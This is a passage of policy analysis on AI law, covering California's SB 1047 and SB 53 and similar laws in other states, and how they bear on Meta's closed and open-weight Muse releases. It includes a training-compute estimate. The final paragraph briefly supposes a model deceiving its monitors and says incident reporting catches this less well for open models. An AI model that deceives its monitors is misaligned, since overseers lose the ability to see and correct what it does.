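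Meta presented the closure as temporary and said it hoped to open later versions. It began opening the Muse family in August, when it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough for a single consumer graphics card, under a permissive licence (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). At the release, Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). On 15 October the company published the weights of a much larger model (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

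The veto of SB 1047 came eighteen months before Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, so the bill can't explain that decision. SB 53 doesn't explain it well either, because the law was in force both when Meta launched the closed model in April and when it published weights in August and October. Startups that relied on Llama had always depended on Meta seeing openness as in its interest, and in April they suffered roughly the loss that critics had expected from SB 1047. This weakens the claim that Meta would keep publishing its best models unless legislation deterred it. It doesn't refute the critics' argument, though, because a modest legal risk could lead a company to stop publishing weights if its commercial reasons for and against openness are closely balanced.

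SB 1047 might not have applied to Muse Spark Open at all. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a short piece of text. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, Meta's figure of 3.8×10^25 FLOP implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them at a time:

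*10^26 ÷ (6 × 42 billion) ≈ 397 trillion tokens*

Meta would have needed about 25 times as much text as it used for Llama 3.1 to reach the threshold that way. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, so the model may have reached it anyway. But the bill that critics expected to destroy open AI would quite possibly not have covered the most capable open-weight model from an American company.

Meta's title claims the lead only among American models because the best open-weight models now come from China. A vetoed bill can't have caused that, but the Chinese models affect both sides of the calculation. If a Californian startup can switch to a Chinese model that is nearly as good, it loses less when an American developer keeps its weights closed, so *E* is smaller. But a criminal can download the same Chinese model, so closing the American one prevents less harm, and *s*, the share of the harm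 that the law prevents, is smaller too. California would also struggle to collect a penalty from a foreign developer with no business or assets in the state.

### Open release under the current laws

SB 53's definition of deployment includes making a model available for other people to modify or copy, so a large developer has to publish the same report for an open frontier model as for a closed one. The law has no shutdown duty, and it doesn't make the developer responsible for what others do with the weights. The security practices that a company has to describe concern "unreleased" weights, so it remains free to publish them. Wiener's office said the law put into statute the voluntary commitments that companies, including Meta, had already made.

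New York and Illinois share California's definitions, so their laws should treat open release in much the same way. The first step of the critics' argument fails under all three laws, because a developer that publishes its weights takes on little legal risk from derivative models beyond what ordinary negligence law already imposes.

SB 53 is less clear about fine-tuning. It counts the computing power used for a model's original training together with that used for any later fine-tuning, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's $10 million test. A startup that spends $1 million modifying someone else's frontier model could arguably become a frontier developer itself. It would have few duties while its revenue stayed below $500 million, but under SB 1047 it would have had none.

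Incident reporting also works less well for open models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can notice when the model deceives its monitors or a user tries to build a weapon, and report it to the state. After publishing a model's weights, a company usually learns of such incidents only if someone tells it. Developers who see the least of what their models do will therefore have the least to report, whether or not their models are safe.
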